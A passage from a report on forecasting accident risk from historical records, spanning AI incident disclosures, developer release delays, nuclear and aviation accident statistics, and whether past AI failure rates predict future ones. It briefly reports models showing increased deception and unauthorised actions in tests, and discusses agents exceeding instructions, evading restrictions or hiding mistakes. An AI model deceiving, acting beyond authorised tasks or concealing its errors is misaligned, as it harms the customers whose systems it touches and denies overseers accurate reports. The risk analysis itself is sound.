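| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50.0% |

The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%. What they disclosed depended heavily on who was likely to be harmed. Their filings covered the type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as chatbots giving false information, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation. To check whether the difference was due to chance, the researchers shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents. The shuffled data implied that companies would have disclosed 29% of the social harms in advance, but they had disclosed only 1%.

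This fits the idea that companies pay most attention to harm that might cost them money. It doesn't show that they prevent the harms they disclose or neglect the others. Tesla, for example, had disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents.

The share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. That may be partly because warnings about AI have become routine. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that corporate warnings about cybersecurity became less informative after official guidance in 2011, because companies began including them regardless of their actual risk.

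The comparison also uses a lenient standard, counting a general sentence about a type of risk as disclosure. It leaves out companies that don't file with the commission, such as OpenAI, which had more recorded incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

Disclosure may make companies more careful if it is specific enough. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings.

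### Competition between AI developers

AI developers face commercial pressure similar to that on mines during a price boom, because customers are waiting and every week of delay costs them money. In autumn 2026, two leading developers chose to wait before releasing models, although people often argue that competition forces developers to release models before they are safe.

OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

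In November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

These decisions are good evidence that competitive pressure does not always override safety concerns, but weak evidence about what usually happens, because companies like to announce that they put safety first, and a company that releases a model despite a worrying test result has little reason to say so.

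The delays also set the developers back fairly little. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. A developer may also lose more by releasing an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions than by holding it back, because the agent can damage a customer's systems.

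To measure the effect of competition, an assessor would need each developer's test results for every model it considered releasing, including the ones it held back. If developers released models with similar results after less testing whenever a rival had just taken the lead, competition would be the most likely explanation.

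## Forecasting from the record

Anyone who uses a past accident rate as a forecast assumes that the rate will stay the same or change predictably. Few technologies have records long enough to check that assumption, but airliners and nuclear power stations do.

### Whether accidents become rarer with experience

The airline accident rate in the mid-2010s was about a third of its level in the early 1970s, according to Ritterson and Casagrande, who give some of the credit to shared reports of mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a system that lets crews report mistakes without fear of punishment. Engines,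 radar and cockpit alarms also improved, so nobody knows how much of the fall in accidents came from the reports.

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even rare faults soon appear in the record. The record for nuclear power is harder to interpret because the world has only about 440 power reactors. Rose and Sweeting (2018), in *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, measured experience in reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). In the longer of the two accident lists they used, compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, the chance of an accident or incident fell from 1% per reactor-year in 1963 to 0.4% in 2010. Experience grew 153-fold over that period, so the rate fell by only about 12% for each doubling of experience.

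The shorter list, from the *Guardian*, had 16 usable accidents and showed no learning, but its margin of error allows anything from a sixfold fall in the accident rate to a fourfold rise. In Sovacool's list, American reactors have nearly four times as many accidents per reactor-year as reactors elsewhere, either because they are more dangerous or because Americans keep fuller records. If records everywhere became fuller over the decades, the accident rate fell by more than the 2.5-fold seen in his list.

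Core melts, in which nuclear fuel overheats and melts, are too rare to show directly whether the industry is learning to prevent them. Rose and Sweeting count four at power stations in 14,766 reactor-years, or about one every 3,700 reactor-years. By the rule of three, the world's reactors would have to run for about 25 years without a melt before anyone could be confident that the rate had fallen below one in 3,700.

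*Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using near misses. A precursor is an event that would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong. Engineers estimate the chance that each precursor would have ended in core damage, add these chances up, and divide by the number of reactor-years. For example, three hypothetical precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, with chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, give a rate of about one core-damage accident per 9,000 reactor-years.

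This estimate fell about a hundredfold at American reactors after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, which led to better equipment and training. The result is encouraging, but one of the researchers works at a Swiss nuclear plant, and the method may miss rare disasters that nobody designed for. The American regulator's risk models omitted 30% of the significant precursors between 2000 and 2010.

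### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that no amount of experience will bring the accident rate to zero in systems that are complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that parts affect each other in ways operators can't foresee, and tight coupling means that each step follows so quickly from the last that nobody has time to intervene.

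His main example was Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Other instruments suggested that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. Each failure was minor, but together they melted about half the core.

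Perrow also thought that safety devices could make things worse by adding complexity. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate that designers had added as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents. They looked at aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant. These organisations trained constantly, kept backups for people as well as machines, and let whoever was closest to a problem act on it. On a carrier, even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Their work became known as high-reliability theory.

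Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested the two theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long list of near misses in the archives, even though the case had seemed to favour the Berkeley group, since the armed forces had money and discipline and had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to signal nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer drove onto the runway, flashing his headlights, to stop them.

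In 1968 a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was there as a backup, to report whether an attack had destroyed the station. If it had crashed into the station, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the evidence better, and that the good record owed a lot to luck. He also found that military units often hid their mistakes or blamed individuals, which made it harder for others to learn. La Porte replied that his group had described a few unusual organisations and had never promised that others could match them, so the two theories disagree less than they seem to.

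Neither theory predicts a rate, which makes both hard to test. Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, say that the number of core melts supports Perrow. But one melt in 3,700 reactor-years is compatible with either theory, because even high reliability allows some accidents. The trend is more informative, because the rate should eventually stop falling if Perrow is right. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, found that the rate of nuclear accidents costing at least $20 million declined from the 1970s, dropped sharply after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, and then levelled off at 0.2% to 0.3% per reactor per year. That looks like a floor, although there were too few later accidents to rule out a slow decline. The airline record looks more like continued learning, but Perrow thought airlines had special advantages, including a huge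 number of flights to learn from and powerful passengers who care about safety.

### Disasters larger than any on record

Even a constant accident rate may forecast total harm badly, because the next accident could be far larger than any before it. People's heights don't behave like this, since nobody is ten times as tall as average. Accidents and wars often do, and statisticians commonly describe them with a power law:

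expected accidents with at least *x* deaths = *N* × (*m* / *x*)^α

Here *N* is the number of accidents with at least *m* deaths, and the exponent α determines how quickly accidents become rarer as the death toll rises. If a technology has had 100 accidents with at least 10 deaths and α = 1, we would expect 10 of them to have had at least 100 deaths.

| At least this many deaths | α = 0.55 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
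|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 28 | 10 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 8 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |

With α = 1, the assessor should expect 0.1 accidents with at least 10,000 deaths for every 100 in the record, so most records of 100 accidents would contain none. Leaving such accidents out of the forecast would still be a serious mistake. The 90 accidents with 10 to 100 deaths would kill about 2,300 people in total, as would the nine with 100 to 1,000 deaths. The expected toll from accidents with 10,000 to 100,000 deaths is also about 2,300, although there is only a 9% chance that the record contains at least one. If α is below 1, larger accidents contribute more to the expected toll than smaller ones.

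Extrapolating is risky too. With 100 accidents, the 95% interval for an estimated exponent of 1 runs from about 0.8 to 1.2. Across that seemingly narrow interval, the expected number of accidents with at least 10,000 deaths varies sixteenfold, from 0.025 to 0.4. The formula also assumes that the largest accidents follow the same pattern as the rest.

### The cost of nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette applied this method to 174 nuclear accidents between 1946 and 2014. They estimated the cost of each accident in dollars, counting property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost electricity and court claims, and added $6 million for each death. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan accounted for nearly 60% of the total cost.

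Around 1980, the median cost of accidents costing at least $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail of the cost distribution became much heavier, with an exponent of about 0.55. The researchers suggest that reforms after Three Mile Island reduced moderate accidents without preventing extreme ones. They also mention that the industry may have begun reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median even if nothing else changed.

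Wheatley and colleagues found signs that the worst nuclear accidents are worse than even a power law would predict. On a scale of radiation released, where each step means ten times as much, Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and the 1957 explosion at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union scored between 7 and 8. No other accident scored above 5. They call such outliers "dragon kings" and suggest that, past a certain point, one failure sets off the next and the accident grows out of control. The statistical test was significant (p = 0.04), but it used only 15 accidents.

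Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette put the chance of a nuclear accident at least as costly as Fukushima at about 1.3% a year, or 50% over about 50 years. They stress that the uncertainty is tremendous. This forecast uses the higher of their two accident rates and an especially heavy tail for the largest accidents. With the lower rate and the plain power law, their formula gives 50% over about 130 years. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a later analysis of 216 events, they widened the forecast to 60 to 150 years.

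The average yearly cost is even less certain. Worldwide, it is about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and $5.5 billion if the limit is ten times higher. With an exponent below 1 and no limit, the average is infinite.

Some nuclear experts reject this kind of calculation because, they argue, every reactor is different and engineers fix the fault after each accident, so the next accident happens at a different kind of plant. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers face the same difficulty with all their customers and still find stable patterns. Another objection is that the dollar measure includes the cost of society's reaction. An accident costs more if the government evacuates a wide area than if it does little, even if the amount of radiation released is the same.

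Two of the researchers have since contributed to work more favorable to nuclear power. The precursor study assumes one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years, at an average cost of $100 billion. That is $10 million per reactor-year, or about 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, several times less than the external costs of fossil fuels. Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, attribute 95% of the risk to external factors. They calculate that reactors designed to withstand these factors could reduce Fukushima-scale accidents to about one every 300 years worldwide.

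### Predicted and observed meltdowns

Before a reactor has any record, engineers estimate its risk through probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the ways it could fail and multiply the chances of the steps leading to each failure. The first big study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor-year. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) lists much lower figures for newer designs, including about seven in ten million for the French EPR.

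To compare these predictions with the record, an assessor first has to settle the number of core melts.

| Count | Core melts | Reactor-years | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and Sweeting | 4 | 14,766 | 1 in 3,700 |
| Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues | 5 | about 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |

The counts differ partly because Rose and Sweeting count the three reactor melts at Fukushima as one, since a single earthquake and tsunami caused them all, while the others count each reactor. Raju also includes three smaller melts in France and East Germany.

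The cautious approach is to count only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, as three independent events in 15,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were one in 100,000 reactor-years, the standard that regulators now expect of new plants, the chance of three or more events would have been about 0.05%. The chance rises to 4% at a rate of one in 20,000, and to 19% at one in 10,000, the standard for older plants. The record therefore rules out a rate of one in 100,000 for past reactors but is compatible with one in 10,000.

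When predictions are too low, the usual reason is that they multiply the failure rates of precautions as though they were independent, an error that also undermined Fouchier's estimate for his bird flu laboratory. In 1966 General Electric calculated that its reactors had a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe each year, because three systems would each have to fail and each failed once in a hundred years. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. If each had an independent one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years, but the tsunami disabled 12 at once. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds the same weakness in engineers' models of accident costs, which predict a thin tail when the record has a fat one.

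Defenders of the method say that many assessments covered only failures inside the plant and left out floods and earthquakes. That is a fair defence of the method, but it doesn't excuse quoting the results as the total risk.

Raju argues that the record also rules out the figures for new designs. He allows for improvement over time, but assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer since the early days. The hundredfold fall in the precursor study would already exceed that limit, and the EPR would have to be about 740 times as safe as Raju's historical average. Past accidents can't prove that this is impossible, but confirming the EPR's figure by experience would take more than 4 million reactor-years without a core melt.

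Boeing estimated that the lithium-ion batteries in its 787 airliner would give off smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in the first 52,000. Decades of safe flying with older batteries did little to help predict how the new ones would fail.

### Zero accidents under two priors

When a technology has had no accidents, the forecast depends mostly on what the assessor believed beforehand. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor states that belief explicitly as a prior, which gives a probability to each possible accident rate. The assessor then multiplies each probability by the chance of seeing the actual record if that rate were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. These new probabilities are the updated belief, or posterior.

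Raju uses India as an example. Its reactors had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident, and officials called the record impeccable. Suppose the assessor knows nothing else and starts by treating every rate as equally likely. For any rate λ, the chance of seeing no accidents in 394 reactor-years is e^(−394λ). The updated probability that the true rate is below some value *r* is then

1 − e^(−394*r*)

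For a rate of one in 1,000 reactor-years, this gives 33%. So even after 394 accident-free reactor-years, the assessor should think that Indian reactors probably melt down more often than that.

That conclusion is too pessimistic, because the assessor also has the record of other countries' reactors, which had eight melts in 14,853 reactor-years by Raju's count. If Indian reactors are roughly like the rest, the assessor can use that record as the prior. Adding the two records gives eight melts in 15,247 reactor-years. If all rates are treated as equally likely at the start, the average estimate after *n* events in *T* years is (*n* + 1) / *T*.

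| After 394 years without an accident | Every rate equally likely | World record as prior |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the rate | 1 in 394 | 1 in 1,694 |
| Probability that it is below 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 97% |
| Probability that it is below 1 in 3,700 | 10% | 2.5% |

Estimates from the same 394 years differ by a factor of more than four. With the world record as the prior, India's own experience moves the estimate only from 1 in 1,650 to 1 in 1,694.

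An assessor who thinks Indian reactors are twice as safe as others can account for that by counting each foreign reactor-year twice. This lowers the estimate to about 1 in 3,300, a large improvement that comes entirely from the assumption. Raju suggests basing the adjustment on the number of minor incidents in each country, but a country that reports few incidents may be safe or keep poor records.

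### When the calculation itself is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a very low risk estimate is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and gives the catastrophe only a one in 1,000 chance of happening if it is. Multiplying these gives a one in a million chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. That is a thousand times the report's own figure, so almost all the risk comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

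One in 1,000 probably understates the chance that the report is wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if they examined all of them as closely as the top journals do. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the calculations.

A flawed argument for a moderate estimate might just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it, but an estimate of one in a billion has far more room to rise than to fall. A bigger difficulty is choosing the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If the reader had picked one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total would have been only two in a billion. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that a tiny estimate is fragile than for replacing it. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes the estimate more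 reliable, because both arguments would have to be wrong.

Risk estimates can change greatly between assessments, as they did for a planned American laboratory. The Department of Homeland Security wanted to study foot-and-mouth disease and other animal diseases at a new site in Manhattan, Kansas, in cattle country. Its 2010 risk assessment implied a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years, at a cost of $9 billion to $50 billion. The 2012 version put the chance at 0.11%. The annual estimate therefore fell roughly a thousandfold in two years, from about 2.4% to about 0.002%.

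The National Research Council's *Overall Assessment, Findings, and Conclusions* called the new version a substantial improvement, with clearer and more conventional methods, but the Council's reviewers did not believe the result. Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, quote the reviewers' finding that the very low probabilities rested on "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates". The reviewers also thought the analysts had underestimated how much infectious material could escape and had mishandled how one failure makes another more likely.

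The formula shows roughly how much such criticism can change the estimated risk. If a reader thinks there is a one in ten chance that the second calculation is badly wrong, and that the first would then be about right, the risk over 50 years is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 0.11%, or about 7%, which is more than 60 times the official figure. The laboratory's own record won't resolve the question soon, because ruling out the first estimate would take about 125 years without an escape.

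### Disasters that leave nobody to count them

A record can also understate the danger because a bad enough disaster would have left nobody to read it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this an "anthropic shadow" in 2010. If a catastrophe struck half of 1,000 Earth-like planets and killed everyone on 90% of those it struck, people would survive on 50 of the 500 stricken planets and on all 500 of the others. Only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have the catastrophe in their past, although the true frequency was 50%. Survivors who relied on their own planets' histories would underestimate the danger more than fivefold.

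This matters only for disasters that could kill nearly everyone. It doesn't distort counts of plane crashes or laboratory infections, and it has little effect on counts of near misses, because people survive those and can record them.

Critics object that it is a mistake to treat our survival as something that had to happen, because survival is itself evidence about the risk. Suppose a technology has either no chance of causing extinction or a 10% chance each year. At 10% a year, humanity would have only a 0.5% chance of lasting 50 years, so people who survive that long have good reason to believe in the lower risk.

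If there are enough inhabited planets, some people will survive even when the risk is high, and they will see the same clean record as people would if the risk were low. Philosophers disagree about whether that record should reassure them, because they disagree about how someone should reason about being one observer among many. Under either view, the safest approach for a practical forecast is not to rely heavily on the absence of extinction. Near misses and smaller disasters provide more information.

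### Carrying a rate from one technology to another

Assessors often have to borrow a rate from another field because the new technology has no record of its own. Ritterson and Casagrande's firm, for example, used aerospace and nuclear figures to estimate human error in laboratories. This is reasonable for a mistake such as ignoring an alarm, since people's attention fails in much the same way in a laboratory and in a control room. Their model put the chance that someone would respond wrongly to an airflow alarm at about 30 times the chance that the exhaust fan would fail.

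Other uses of borrowed rates are more doubtful. Klotz and Sylvester took the 2.4% yearly risk from the first Kansas assessment and applied it, as a worst case, to ten laboratories working on dangerous influenza for ten years. This gave a 91% chance of at least one escape, compared with 18% using the rate from American select agent laboratories. But the Kansas figure was for a virus that infects cattle, in a building designed to hold infected livestock, and an influenza laboratory has different animals, equipment and neighbours.

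The questions in this table can help an assessor decide whether a rate will carry over. The second column shows how they apply to the step from today's AI systems to more capable ones.

| Question | From today's AI to more capable systems |
|---|---|
| Does harm come about in the same way? | Partly. Unclear instructions could mislead both, but a more capable agent may find ways around a restriction that today's agents miss. |
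| Does one unit of activity mean the same thing? | Often not. A task that lasts a week has more chances to go wrong than one that lasts ten minutes. |
| Do the same safeguards work? | Perhaps not. People who can check today's work may be unable to follow a more capable system's. |
| Could one cause produce many failures at once? | Yes, for both. Copies of a model share its faults, as Fukushima's generators shared a flood. |
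| Is the worst outcome about the same size? | Probably not. It grows with what the system can do and what people let it control. |
| Will people see small failures first? | Usually, if developers keep full records and search them. A system that hides its mistakes would remove this warning. |

There is still a good case for using the past, because without a record people fall back on intuition, which is no more likely to be right. Some past AI rates have also predicted later ones well. Waymo's advantage over human drivers in injury crashes was about the same after 271 million miles as after 50 million, although its software and the cities it served had changed. Small failures can serve as precursors of larger ones, as they do in nuclear power, and AI developers can collect far more of them than reactor operators can.

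The argument against this is that Waymo's cars were still doing the same job, whereas agents given new jobs are less predictable. Even on the same hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5's rate of unauthorised action was about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's, so one model's rate would have been a poor forecast of the other's. Developers also release new models so often that each one has only a short record before the next comes out.

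The accident rate could fall while the danger rises. Suppose, as an invented example, that today's agents exceed their instructions in one task in 10,000, and that one in 1,000 of those cases does serious harm. That is one serious accident in 10 million tasks. If the next model exceeds its instructions half as often, but one in ten of those cases does serious harm, there is one serious accident in 200,000 tasks, which is 50 times the earlier rate.

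*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares this situation with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, when the engineers who warned against the launch also had no large statistical trials to rely on. The paper argues that rough expert judgement is unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. The shuttle's later record supports listening to engineers. Some NASA managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at one in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer one in 100, and the programme lost two shuttles in 135 flights. However, the engineers knew the hardware and had seen damaged seals from earlier launches, whereas experts on future AI have to judge systems that nobody has built.

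For AI, the historical record is most useful for estimating how often agents make the first mistake and least useful for estimating how much harm could follow. Developers could test how well one model's rate of mistakes predicts the next model's. Before each release, they could write down a forecast based on the previous model's record, such as 20 unauthorised actions in 10,000 tasks, and then run the new model on the same tasks. After several releases, they could use the typical gap between forecast and result to set the width of the next forecast's interval. No comparable test exists for the largest accident, so forecasters have to start from what the system could reach and damage if every safeguard failed at once.
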